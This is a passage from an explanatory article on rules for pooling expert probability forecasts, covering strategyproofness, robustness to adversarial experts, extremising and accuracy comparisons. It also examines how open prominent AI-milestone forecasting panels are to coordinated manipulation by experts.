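| Expert 3 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Median | 50% | 25% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The median probabilities add up to 95% rather than 100%. The medians of the ratios are inconsistent too. The median ratios of A to B and of B to C are both 2, so A should be four times as likely as C, but the median ratio of A to C is also 2.

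Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, turns this difficulty into an impossibility theorem. His main subject is automated market makers, which are programs that trade crypto-assets at prices set by a formula. The people who supply the assets may prefer different formulas, each described by a list of positive weights that add up to one. Combining these lists is mathematically the same problem as pooling probability forecasts. For three or more outcomes and at least two experts, Feys concludes that no pool can have all of these properties:

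- It is externally Bayesian, which means that if everyone receives the same new evidence, the organiser gets the same result whether the experts update before pooling or she updates the pool afterwards.
- It respects unanimity, so if all the experts file the same forecast, she publishes that forecast.
- It is anonymous, so exchanging two experts' reports changes nothing.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in a report cannot make the pool jump.
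- It is nondegenerate, which excludes rules that ignore the reports.
- It is strategyproof when experts measure closeness by the log-ratio distance.

To calculate the log-ratio distance between two forecasts, we take the logarithm of the ratio between each pair of probabilities within each forecast. We then square the difference between the forecasts for each pair, add up the squares, divide by the number of outcomes and take the square root. For a yes/no question, this is the difference in log odds divided by √2.

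In the proof, Feys first uses a 1984 theorem by the statistician Christian Genest, which shows that an externally Bayesian pool with the other properties must be a geometric-mean pool. He then shows that any expert with a weight w between zero and one can make such a pool match his own belief exactly. For every pair of outcomes, the expert reports a log ratio 1/w times as far from the others' average as the one he believes. An expert with a fifth of the weight, for example, reports a log ratio five times as far away. Unequal weights don't remove the incentive to do this unless one expert has all the weight, which violates anonymity.

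Genest's theorem also relies on what Feys calls "regularity hypotheses", which he doesn't spell out. Without them, a rule can have all six properties in the list. One such rule applies to an odd number of experts and three outcomes with probabilities a, b and c. It takes the median of the experts' values of ln a − ln b, then separately the median of ln a + ln b − 2 ln c, and gives the only forecast that has both values. The squared log-ratio distance between two forecasts is half the squared difference in the first quantity plus a sixth of the squared difference in the second. An expert can't bring either median closer to his own value by misreporting, so he can't reduce the distance between the pooled forecast and his own. Shared evidence changes each quantity by the same amount for every expert, so the rule is externally Bayesian. It also has the other four properties.

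This rule lacks a pairwise property, which requires the pooled ratio of two outcomes to depend only on the ratios that the experts gave for those two. Under the rule, the published ratio of A to C can change when the experts change only their ratio of A to B. The result also depends on which outcome the organiser treats as C. Feys states the pairwise property explicitly in his theorem about market makers, and the impossibility for forecasts holds once the property is added to the list of conditions.

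The pairwise property rules out medians because ratios have to be consistent. Let u be the list of the experts' log ratios of A to B, and v the list for B to C. Their log ratios of A to C are then u + v. If f, g and h are the formulas for the three pooled log ratios, they must satisfy

f(u) + g(v) = h(u + v)

for all possible reports. The only continuous solutions are weighted sums plus constants, and Feys's remaining fairness conditions remove the constants and make the weights add up to one. That leaves the geometric-mean pool. The three experts in the table show that the median doesn't satisfy the equation.

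With two outcomes there is only one ratio, so the equation places no restriction on the rule. In this case, medians of log odds satisfy all of Feys's fairness conditions and are strategyproof. The ordinary median is also externally Bayesian. For example, if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the median odds double too. But an expert can still manipulate the geometric-mean pool when there are two outcomes, as the example of the expert at 40% showed.

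### Other ways to measure closeness

Feys defends the log-ratio distance as the natural one for this pool because the geometric-mean pool is the forecast that minimises the weighted sum of squared log-ratio distances to the reports, but experts may care about something else. Laraki and Varloot point out that if experts could have any preferences over probability forecasts, dictatorship would be the only strategyproof rule, by classic theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. If each expert instead measures closeness by adding up the absolute differences in probability, researchers have found anonymous strategyproof rules for more than two outcomes. This assumption is as narrow as Feys's, since under either one each belief determines exactly one ranking of all possible forecasts.

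Other results start from the linear pool. According to Feys, Dietrich and List (2025) require that each proposition's probability be separately protected against manipulation, and they reach an impossibility result in a setting where only the linear pool meets the natural conditions.

Chambers and colleagues object to choosing a distance in advance. They argue that one cannot predict how experts will manipulate a forecast without specifying the decision that depends on it, so they model an investment. They also require only that a rule be Nash-implementable, which is weaker than strategyproofness. A rule is Nash-implementable if the organiser can design a procedure whose equilibrium always gives the result that the rule would have given for the true beliefs, even if nobody reports honestly. They find a condition that every such rule must meet, and prove that it is also sufficient when the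 rule satisfies a mild unanimity requirement. The condition doesn't depend on the experts' risk aversion, but it does rely on their knowing one another's beliefs, which is more plausible for a small committee than for a large survey.

### Forecasts of dates

Neither the log-ratio distance nor the sum of absolute differences takes the order of dates into account. If an expert is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2027, a pool that is certain of 2028 should seem closer to him than one that is certain of 2045, but both distances treat the two errors alike.

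Laraki and Varloot therefore work with cumulative forecasts, which give the probability that the event will have happened by each date. They call a rule level-strategyproof if, for every date, no expert can bring the pooled probability closer to his own by misreporting. This property suits decisions that depend on a threshold, even if nobody yet knows which threshold will matter. They have in mind panels that can't be paid for accuracy, because the event is too far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic.

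The simplest such rule, the middlemost cumulative, takes the median of the experts' probabilities of arrival before each date. Unlike separate medians for each period, these medians are always consistent with one another, because the median can't fall from one date to the next if no expert's probability does. In the earlier example, where one expert's report of 0% for arrival before 2031 brought the geometric-mean pool to zero, the other four experts reported 40%, so the middlemost cumulative gives 40%.

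The rule makes little use of the other experts' opinions. Suppose three experts give these cumulative forecasts:

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Middle expert | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| Late expert | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| Middlemost cumulative | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| Proportional cumulative | 33% | 33% | 67% |

When there is an odd number of experts and their curves don't cross, the middlemost cumulative always repeats the middle expert's forecast. Laraki and Varloot consider this lack of diversity the method's main drawback.

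Their second rule, the proportional cumulative, gives every expert some influence. If each expert is certain of a single date, it returns the weighted average of their forecasts, and it is the only level-strategyproof rule that does so. By Moulin's theorem, the phantoms for n equally weighted experts are then at 1/n, 2/n and so on, as in the equilibrium of the linear pool. With three such experts, the pooled curve follows the early expert's curve up to one third, the middle expert's from there to two thirds, and the late expert's above that, with flat stretches in between.

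Those flat stretches can be misleading. In the table, the proportional cumulative stays at 33% from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030, so it gives no chance to arrival in 2029 or 2030, although the three experts gave that period 20%, 15% and 8%. Laraki and Varloot prove that the middlemost cumulative, by contrast, gives some probability to any interval that every expert considers possible.

Under either rule, an expert can still manipulate the probability of arrival between two dates. Suppose three experts put arrival by 2028 at 10%, 20% and 30%, and arrival by 2030 at 40%, 60% and 70%. The middlemost cumulative gives 20% and 60%, so the pooled probability of arrival between those dates is 40%. The first expert believes it should be 30%. If he reports 30% for 2028, the median for that date rises to 30% and the probability for the period falls to the 30% he wanted. This moves the pooled forecast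 for 2028 further from his own 10%, but he may not care about that forecast.

### Discarding the highest and lowest reports

Strategyproofness protects the organiser from experts who want the pool to match their own beliefs, but an expert who wants to mislead her may not have that aim. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case performance against such experts.

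In their model, n experts answer a yes/no question, and each can say only "high" or "low". Honest experts report the signal they receive. They are all equally accurate, but their errors may be related in ways the organiser doesn't know. Up to k experts are adversaries who know the true answer and everyone else's reports, and who coordinate their own. The organiser judges a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus the loss of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to one another.

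Under absolute loss, which is the distance between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, the best rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If x experts say "high", the forecast is

(x − k) / (n − 2k)

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least n − k. With ten experts, two possible adversaries and seven reports of "high", the forecast is 5/6, or 83%.

Let e be the probability that an honest expert's signal is wrong, and γ the fraction of adversaries, k/n. The worst-case regret is

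e(1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)

If honest experts are wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is true, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the regret is 0.20 without adversaries. It rises to 0.225 when 10% of the panel is adversarial, 0.27 at 20%, and 0.35 at 30%. Adding experts doesn't reduce the regret if the fraction of adversaries stays the same. The theorem holds in this example up to an adversarial fraction of 37.5%. Above that, the best the organiser can do is ignore the reports and always give the same answer.

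She also has to choose k without knowing how many adversaries there are. Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in line with the error in her estimate.

The guarantees are weaker under squared loss, which suits probability forecasts better. If the organiser doesn't know how accurate the experts are or how likely the event was beforehand, her best worst-case choice is to forecast 50% whatever they report. If she knows only the prior probability, she should always report that. Both results hold even if everyone is honest. If she knows all these quantities, the best rule again treats the k most extreme reports on each side as uninformative, but its forecasts stop short of 0% and 100%. With the accuracy assumed above and a tenth of the panel adversarial, they range from 22.5% to 77.5%. The regret due to adversaries grows in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ)², compared with γ/(1 − 2γ) under absolute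 loss.

Guo and Kong tested their rule for squared loss on 100 image classifiers and added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule had lower regret than the plain average or a majority vote, though the majority vote came close. The plain average worked well with a few adversaries but got worse quickly as their number grew.

These guarantees apply to experts who can say only "high" or "low", not to experts who report probabilities. Guo and Kong show that with richer reports and more varied relationships between the experts' information, a small group of adversaries can do serious damage even to the best rule. The damage depends on how far k experts could shift the forecast of someone who knew exactly how to combine everyone's information.

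Designing a rule for the worst case can make it very cautious even when every expert is honest. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) assumes honest experts who each report the median of their forecast for a quantity with known limits. Its best rule for squared loss gives the average of n experts' reports a weight of 1/n, or 20% with five experts, and puts the rest on the midpoint of the possible range.

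### The five-expert panel under attack

The table compares five rules on the AI panel. The capped pool raises reports below 1% to 1%, lowers reports above 99% to 99%, and then takes the geometric mean. The trimmed pool drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the log odds of the other three.

| Rule | Honest reports | 5% expert reports one in a million | 40% and 70% experts both report 99.9999% | 5% and 70% experts both file 25.9% |
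|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric-mean pool | 22.8% | 3.3% | 98.6% | 22.8% |
| Capped pool | 22.8% | 17.5% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Trimmed pool | 20.9% | 20.9% | 96.8% | 23.8% |
| Median | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 25.9% |
| Linear pool | 29.0% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

Trimming and the median both fully protect the pool against the lone sceptic. His honest report was already the lowest, so trimming would have discarded it anyway, and lowering it further doesn't change the median. The cap limits the damage to about five percentage points but also makes the attack cheaper. If the organiser pays $100 per unit of logarithmic score, the sceptic loses an expected $4 by reporting 1%, compared with $49 by reporting one in a million.

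Two attackers on the same side defeat the trimmed pool, because it discards only one of their reports. The organiser would have to drop two reports from each end to guard against both, which on a panel of five leaves only the median. The trimmed pool also isn't strategyproof against a single expert in the middle of the panel. If the expert at 40% reports 99%, the rule discards his report instead of the optimist's 70%, which raises the result from 20.9% to 28.7%.

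The ranking reverses in the last column. The profitable joint report leaves the geometric-mean pool unchanged but raises the trimmed pool, because the sceptic and the optimist are no longer the extremes that trimming discards. The geometric-mean pool is safe from this joint report because it depends only on the sum of the log odds, which is also why a single expert can move it so far.

The capped pool keeps some of both protections, provided the organiser applies the limits to the reports themselves and scores the same numbers she pools. Suppose the sceptic believes 0.5%. If the form accepts nothing below 1%, he reports 1%, and the pair's best joint report is the pool of 1% and 70%, which leaves the panel's forecast at 17.5%. If the organiser instead accepts and scores 0.5% but raises it to 1% when she calculates the pool, the pair's best joint report is the pool of 0.5% and 70%, which is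 9.8%. That is within her limits, so she uses it unchanged, and the panel's forecast falls to 15.6%.

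## How accurate is the geometric mean compared with the alternatives?

For human forecasts, the geometric-mean pool has usually been slightly more accurate than the linear pool and the median. On the forecasting site Metaculus in 2021, its logarithmic score was better than the linear pool's by about 0.02 per question and better than the median's by about 0.01. It has shown no consistent advantage in recent comparisons that use AI models as forecasters.

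### Updating before or after pooling

One theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that when all the experts receive the same new evidence, updating their individual forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast.

Suppose two equally weighted experts put the probability that AI will reach a milestone at 20% and 50%. A test then produces a result that is four times as likely if AI will reach the milestone as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 80%.

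| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric-mean pool | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Linear pool | 68.3% | 65.0% |

The geometric-mean pool gives the same answer whether the experts update on the evidence before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled forecast afterwards. The evidence adds ln 4 to each expert's log odds, so their weighted average also rises by ln 4, provided the weights add up to one. Genest's theorem shows that, under some further conditions, no other kind of pool does this. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, call the geometric-mean pool the most natural method with this property. An organiser who uses it can update last year's survey herself when everyone agrees on what a new result implies.

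A defender of the linear pool can reply that the organiser should have updated the weights. Suppose the test result had an 80% chance of appearing if the milestone was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The expert who forecast 20% for the milestone would have given the result a probability of 0.32, and the expert who forecast 50% would have given it 0.5. If the weights represent the chance that each expert has the right model, the organiser should now raise the second expert's weight from 50% to 0.5/0.82, or 61%. With the new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts, 50% and 80%, is 68.3%, the same as if she had pooled first and then updated. External Bayesianity is therefore an advantage of the geometric mean only if the evidence gives the organiser no reason to change her opinion of the experts.

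### The record with human forecasters

The best-known academic comparison, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), used forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric-mean pool had a lower squared error than the linear pool or the median, and a version that moved the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100% did better still. David Seaver found little difference between the linear and geometric pools in a 1978 experiment in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The forecasts lay between 5% and 95%, where the two pools are usually close.

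The table gives average scores for a larger set of questions, the 899 yes/no questions on Metaculus that had resolved by 2021. Higher (less negative) logarithmic scores and lower squared errors are better. The squared error is the Brier score as forecasting sites usually report it, which is half the quadratic score used so far, without the minus sign. In the first two columns, recent forecasts have more weight than old ones.

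| Method | Logarithmic score | Squared error | Logarithmic score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.392 | 0.122 | −0.439 |
| Median | −0.381 | 0.121 | −0.418 |
| Geometric-mean pool | −0.370 | 0.116 | −0.410 |
| Linear pool, extremised | −0.355 | 0.112 | −0.399 |
| Geometric-mean pool, extremised | −0.350 | 0.111 | −0.391 |

Switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean improves the score by 0.022, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred from 67.6% to 69.1%. Giving more weight to recent forecasts has a larger effect, improving the geometric-mean pool's score by 0.040.

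The last two rows suggest a reason for the geometric mean's lead. Extremising pushes a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%, and when both pools are extremised the gap shrinks from 0.022 to 0.005. Even without extremising, the geometric-mean pool is usually more extreme than the linear pool. Metaculus forecasts were underconfident in the site's early years, so much of the geometric mean's advantage may have come from correcting that underconfidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear pool still trailed when the site's forecasters were better calibrated. On the latest 330 questions in a similar analysis, it scored −0.310, compared with −0.290 for the geometric mean and −0.294 for the median, which had nearly caught up.

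In one comparison, on 847 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities, without rescaling, scored better than the geometric mean of the odds (−0.368 against −0.370), but it lost that lead in a later rerun. For the panel of five, it gives 19.5% instead of 22.8%. Skipping the rescaling lowers every pooled forecast, which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". If the site had worded its questions the other way round, it would have made the forecasts worse.

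These analyses were informal and did not give margins of error. They used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so they are evidence for a geometric-mean pool with limits on the reports, but they can't show how accurate the rule is when an expert may report a probability of one in a million.

### AI models as forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared pooling rules on ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well language models predict real events. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, and tested 1,121 pairs to see whether two weaker models could together match the strongest in their group.

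With equal weights, the linear pool matched or beat the strongest model for 6.2% of pairs, and the geometric mean did so for 4.6%. The geometric mean more often came within 5% of the strongest model's squared error, doing so for 33.5% of pairs compared with 30.8% for the linear pool. The linear pool matched or beat both members of the pair in 65.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for the geometric mean.

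When Peng and colleagues fitted the weights to half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the linear pool matched or beat the strongest model for 28.1% of pairs, compared with 7.5% for log-odds pooling. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, which may have favoured the linear pool. If two models both forecast 50% and that is usually too high, a fitted linear pool can return 40%, but log-odds pooling returns 50% whatever the weights, because the log odds of 50% are zero. Peng and colleagues also fitted the weights by minimising squared error, which is the natural measure for the linear pool. On a second measure, how closely the forecast probabilities matched the frequency of events, the fitted linear pool matched or beat the strongest model for 68.9% of pairs, compared with 26.0% for log-odds pooling.

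*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), another project on the same benchmark, reports a preference for averaging log odds when combining several runs of one AI system, and describes that preference as "empirical, not formal". Part of the benefit comes from how this method handles failed runs, which the system records as 50%. If four runs say 95% and one fails, the linear pool falls to 86%, while the geometric-mean pool falls only to 91%, because a report of 50% has log odds of zero.

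When the forecasts are similar, the choice of rule hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts from its system and measured a squared error of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1138 for the median and 0.1142 for a mean that excluded the highest and lowest forecasts. A single forecast had an error of 0.1182, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing among these three rules. The report's figures don't include a geometric mean. Repeated runs of one model also share most of their information, unlike experts who disagree as widely as those on the AI panel.

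### Extremising

The organiser extremises the AI panel's geometric-mean pool by multiplying its log odds by a factor of 1.5. This lowers the log odds from −1.22 to −1.83 and the forecast from 22.8% to 13.9%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two justifications for moving a pooled forecast further from 50%. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If an event is almost certain, random errors can lower a forecast much more than they can raise it, so the average of many forecasts is too close to 50%. This applies most directly to averages of probabilities. Second, each expert has only part of the group's information and is right to be cautious, but the group knows more and should be more confident.

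An example with two experts illustrates the second reason. Both start at 50%, find independent evidence and arrive at 80%, or odds of four to one. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the two experts' odds to get sixteen to one, or 94%. The geometric-mean pool stays at 80%, so the correct factor by which to multiply its log odds is two. If the experts had read the same evidence, the correct factor would be one. Tammet and colleagues also adjust for overconfidence. When both experts have independent evidence but exaggerate their log odds by a factor of k, the correct factor is 2/k. If k is above two, this factor is below one, and the organiser should pull the pool towards 50%.

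The right factor thus depends on how much the experts' information overlaps and how well calibrated they are, and the organiser seldom knows either. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) look for a rule for combining two honest experts' forecasts that keeps the worst-case regret low. They measure regret under squared loss, again relative to an ideal forecaster who knows how the experts' information is related. If the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying situation, a factor of 1.17 keeps the worst-case regret to 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the linear pool. If the evidence can overlap in any way, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always forecasting 50%.

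Past data can help in choosing an extremising factor, but testing the factor on the same data overstates its benefit. The extremised geometric mean in the Metaculus table used a factor of about 1.55, chosen because it did well on those same questions. A factor of 2.5 lowered the logarithmic score from −0.370 to −0.386 on the 847 questions. A fairer test set the factor using the previous 100 questions each time, and the extremised and ordinary pools then performed almost identically over about the last 200 questions.

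The organiser must also choose a starting point. Multiplying the log odds moves a forecast away from 50%, but evidence moves experts away from whatever they believed beforehand. If b is the log odds of that earlier belief, the adjusted pool has log odds of

b + factor × (average log odds − b)

On Metaculus, 36% of the questions resolved "yes". Using 36% as the starting point instead of 50%, with a factor close to 1.73, improved the score from −0.351 to −0.340, although that percentage was known only in hindsight. On the AI panel, the same factor lowers the forecast to 10.8% if the starting point is 50% but raises it to 30.2% if the starting point is 15%, so an organiser without a reliable base rate doesn't know in which direction to extremise.

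Extremising also strengthens manipulation, because the factor multiplies a coalition's effect on the pool's log odds. If the sceptic on the AI panel reports one in a million, he lowers the ordinary pool from 22.8% to 3.3%, dividing its odds by about 9. With a factor of 1.5, he lowers the extremised pool from 13.9% to 0.6%, dividing its odds by 26. A coalition can also produce the same small shift in the pool's log odds with a smaller distortion. Because the expected loss from a small distortion grows with its square, a factor of 1.5 reduces the coalition's expected loss to 44% of what it would be in the ordinary pool, and a factor of 1.73 reduces it to a third.

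### Small probabilities and large stakes

Suppose a funder must choose between a sure benefit of 10 and a project that yields 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project is worth choosing if its chance of success is above 2%. One expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which gives the project an expected value of about 25, so the funder would choose the project. The geometric-mean pool is 1.04%, which gives it an expected value of about 5, so the funder would take the sure benefit instead.

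The objection to the geometric mean is stronger if the second expert says one in a billion. The linear pool barely changes, but the geometric-mean pool drops to about one in 95,000. Even if success were worth 500,000, the project's expected value would be only about 5, so the funder would take the sure 10. It seems wrong to turn down a prize that large when one of two experts gives it a 10% chance, merely because the other has lowered an already small probability.

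Neyman and Roughgarden defend the geometric mean for calibrated experts because a very small probability can carry a lot of information. An expert is calibrated if, for example, events he gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. They consider one expert who gives an outcome 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. If the first is calibrated, he must have strong evidence against the outcome, while the second has no evidence either way. The geometric pool of about 3% is then more sensible than the linear pool's 25%. The same reasoning applies to the funder's experts if both have considered all the evidence and have good records with small probabilities.

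The reply fails when an expert calculates a small number and reports it without adjusting for the chance that the calculation is wrong. An expert may report one in a billion from a model, for example, although models of that kind are wrong far more often than that. If the two forecasts come from rival models and only one can be right, the linear pool is the correct rule. If the organiser just distrusts tiny numbers, she can limit reports to the range from 1% to 99%. The geometric-mean pool is then 3.2% in both versions of the example and the project goes ahead, but she loses the information from an expert who had good reason to say 0.1%.

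The purpose of the forecast also matters. Suppose the same two figures are the chance that an institution will fail in any given year. If the pooled forecast is treated as a constant yearly risk, the expected lifetime is about 20 years with the linear pool and about 96 with the geometric mean. But if one expert is right and the organiser thinks each is equally likely to be, the expected lifetime is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, which is 505. The linear pool's 5.05% is correct for the first year but not for later years, because each year of survival is evidence for the lower risk. The organiser should work out the consequences of each forecast separately and then average them.

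Past scores provide little evidence about which pool is more accurate for small probabilities. If experts split evenly between 10% and 0.1% on each of 100 questions, the geometric-mean pool predicts about one event and the linear pool about five. An organiser would need many such questions to tell which is closer, and average scores over mostly uncertain questions are little help.

### When the experts coordinate

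All of these comparisons apply different formulas to the same set of reports, so they can't measure how changing the formula would affect what experts report. Experts may adjust their reports to the formula, like the unpaid experts who exaggerated to bring the pool closer to their own beliefs.

If a coalition wants only the largest guaranteed profit, and the organiser's score and payments match her pool, the coalition's joint report leaves the geometric-mean forecast unchanged. The geometric-mean pool's accuracy record from honest reports therefore still applies. The linear pool's record does not, because the joint report would change its forecast.

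The geometric mean's past accuracy is a poor guide when a coalition has an agenda. It does well with honest experts partly because it lets extreme reports move the pool a long way, and a manipulator relies on the same property. Suppose the true chance of the AI panel's milestone is 22.8%, and the sceptic reports one in a million. The expected logarithmic score is then −0.81 for the geometric-mean pool and −0.54 for the linear pool. The difference of 0.26 is about twelve times the geometric mean's average lead on Metaculus, so an attack like this on roughly one question in thirteen would cancel the whole benefit of using it. This is only an illustration, since a typical Metaculus question had about 80 forecasters and one person would have had much less influence.

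Learning the experts' weights from experience doesn't remove the danger of manipulation. Neyman and Roughgarden have a method whose average score approaches that of the best fixed weights, even though the logarithmic score is unbounded, but it relies on calibrated experts. They show why with a panel of two. If an expert with at least half of the weight gives a minute probability to an outcome that then happens, the pool's loss can be arbitrarily large. If the other expert said 50% on that question and is perfect from then on, the organiser's total score will always be worse than if she had trusted him alone. The guarantee still holds if experts understate probabilities by no more than a fixed factor, but a coalition need not keep to such a limit and could report one in a million for an event it considers quite possible.

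## Which forecasts of AI milestones are exposed to coordination?

None of the prominent AI-milestone forecasts described below combines a geometric-mean pool with payment by the logarithmic score. Organisers who score their forecasters publish medians, and those who use the geometric mean don't report paying for accuracy. A coalition that only wants money would therefore gain little by coordinating. The forecasts are more exposed to people who want to change the published number, especially on questions that won't resolve for decades or that the panel itself will resolve.

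### How organisers pool and score

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses neither the geometric mean nor the logarithmic score. For most questions, Murphy and colleagues publish the median forecast. On two questions where experts divide 100% among several scenarios, they publish averages, because medians might not add up to 100%. To show a full distribution, they fit a curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and average the curves, which gives a linear pool. They score yes/no forecasts with the Brier score, single estimates with squared error, and percentiles with a rule based on the distance between forecast and outcome.

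AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. It also uses a linear pool, averaging curves fitted to each researcher's answers about dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results, including at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system will be able to build a payment-processing website by itself. Murphy and colleagues point out that surveys of this kind pay people for taking part, however accurate their forecasts are.

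Metaculus scores forecasts with rescaled forms of the logarithmic score. One of these is the Baseline score, which Metaculus says is positive for forecasts that are better than chance. But its Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a post about its AI questions, Metaculus also described a second aggregate, which weights forecasters by past performance and extremises the result.

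Two other organisations have used the geometric mean. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, asked 11 members about AI, dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Samotsvety (2023) published eight members' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Its pooled figures match the geometric mean of all eight members' odds.

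Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later combined five published forecasts using the weighted geometric mean of their odds. Eight staff members set the weights according to how well calibrated they thought each source was. In the same review, Epoch AI used a linear pool for five mathematical models of AI timelines, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the probability that those assumptions are right.

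| | LEAP | AI Impacts | Metaculus | Samotsvety | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Median, with some linear pools | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of odds |
| Payment | Fee plus prizes | Not tied to accuracy | Points and rankings | None reported | None reported |
| Score | Brier, percentile and squared error | None | Logarithmic | None | None |
| Weights | Match the panel to the invited experts | Equal | Favour recent forecasts | Equal | Set by staff |
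| Size | 339 experts | 2,778 researchers | 314 on one AGI question in 2022 | 11, later 8 | 5 forecasts |
| Who may join | Invited experts and people they recommend | Authors at leading AI venues | Anyone | Invited forecasters | Sources chosen by staff |
| Resolution | From the end of 2025 to 2040 and beyond | Years to decades | Varies by question | 2030 to 2100 | 2030 to 2100 |

### Is there a reward to share?

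Samotsvety's 2023 forecasts show that a coalition may gain little from coordinating its reports once its members have talked. The eight forecasters met to discuss their predictions, and their forecasts for AGI by 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%, with a geometric-mean pool of 63%. If an organiser had paid them $100 per unit of logarithmic score, they could have gained about $18 in total by all reporting 63%. At the same rate, the sceptic at 5% and the optimist at 70% in the panel of five would together gain $65 by both reporting the pool of their two forecasts.

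Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, but forecasters can't transfer points or rankings to one another. Each member of a coalition expects to lose points by reporting something other than their own belief, so members would have to compensate one another with money or favours. Cash prizes would make coordination more attractive, though the best way to coordinate would depend on how the organiser awarded them.

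LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 per survey of five or six questions, whatever they forecast. Murphy and colleagues also offer prizes for accuracy, but in November 2025 they deferred the full rules to a later update. If the prizes rose linearly with accuracy as measured by the Brier score, experts who disagreed on a yes/no question could guarantee themselves a larger total prize by all submitting their linear pool, the average of their forecasts.

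LEAP's percentile questions allow a weaker form of arbitrage. Suppose two experts give 10% and 30% as their median forecasts for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. If both file 20% instead, the sum of their errors never rises, and it falls if the outcome lies between their original forecasts:

| Outcome | Total error, honest reports | Total error, both file 20% |
|---|---|---|
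| 5% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 18% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 40% | 40 points | 40 points |

The pair therefore can't lose in total, but it gains only if the outcome falls between its two honest forecasts. Its joint report can still change the panel's median. If three other experts forecast 12%, 15% and 25%, the median is 15% when the pair reports honestly and 20% when it coordinates.

A single prize for the best forecaster would reverse the incentive to file the same number. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that proper scores no longer guarantee honesty when forecasters compete for one prize. In the panel of five, suppose the whole prize goes to whoever scores best on one yes/no question. With honest reports, the optimist at 70% wins if AI reaches the milestone and the sceptic at 5% wins if it doesn't, so one of them is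 certain to win. If they both filed 25.9%, the expert at 40% would win in the first case and the expert at 10% in the second.

A coalition competing for such a prize should therefore spread out its reports. The expert at 20% has a reason to exaggerate even when acting alone, because an honest report can never win. These incentives are weaker with many questions and several prizes, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. LEAP also awards prizes for written explanations, and it keeps the judging criteria secret so participants can't write to fit them.

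### Who could change the published number?

LEAP deliberately recruits people whom policymakers are likely to consult, including technical staff at leading AI companies. Some of them may have a financial or political interest in how fast the public expects AI to advance. Murphy and colleagues recognise the general danger that people will use a survey to express what they want instead of what they believe, and accuracy prizes are one of their defences against it.

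Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts initially invited but only 8% of respondents, so LEAP weights the answers to restore the 18% share. By itself, this adjustment makes a laboratory employee's answer count about two and a half times as much as another expert's. It corrects for laboratory employees' low response rate, but it would also amplify any distortion they had in common.

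Even so, a median is hard to move on a panel of this size. On the Millennium Prize question, the median was 60% and a quarter of experts gave more than 81%. To raise the median to 81%, experts with about another quarter of the weight would have to move their forecasts from below 81% to above it. Laboratory employees couldn't do this alone, even if all of them tried.

Colleagues who want to coordinate could join LEAP together through its referral scheme. Invited experts recommended 172 more candidates, who had to meet the criteria of another recruitment category or have enough academic citations. These checks excluded only seven of those who enrolled. However, LEAP invites people by name, so it is much harder for one person to hold several places than on an open website.

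Anyone can join Metaculus and forecast, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, so one person might try to open several accounts. If 314 honest forecasters had equal weight and somebody added 31 accounts with very high forecasts, the published median would rise only to about the 55th percentile of the honest forecasts. The effect could be larger because the site gives more weight to recent forecasts, which would favor the new accounts.

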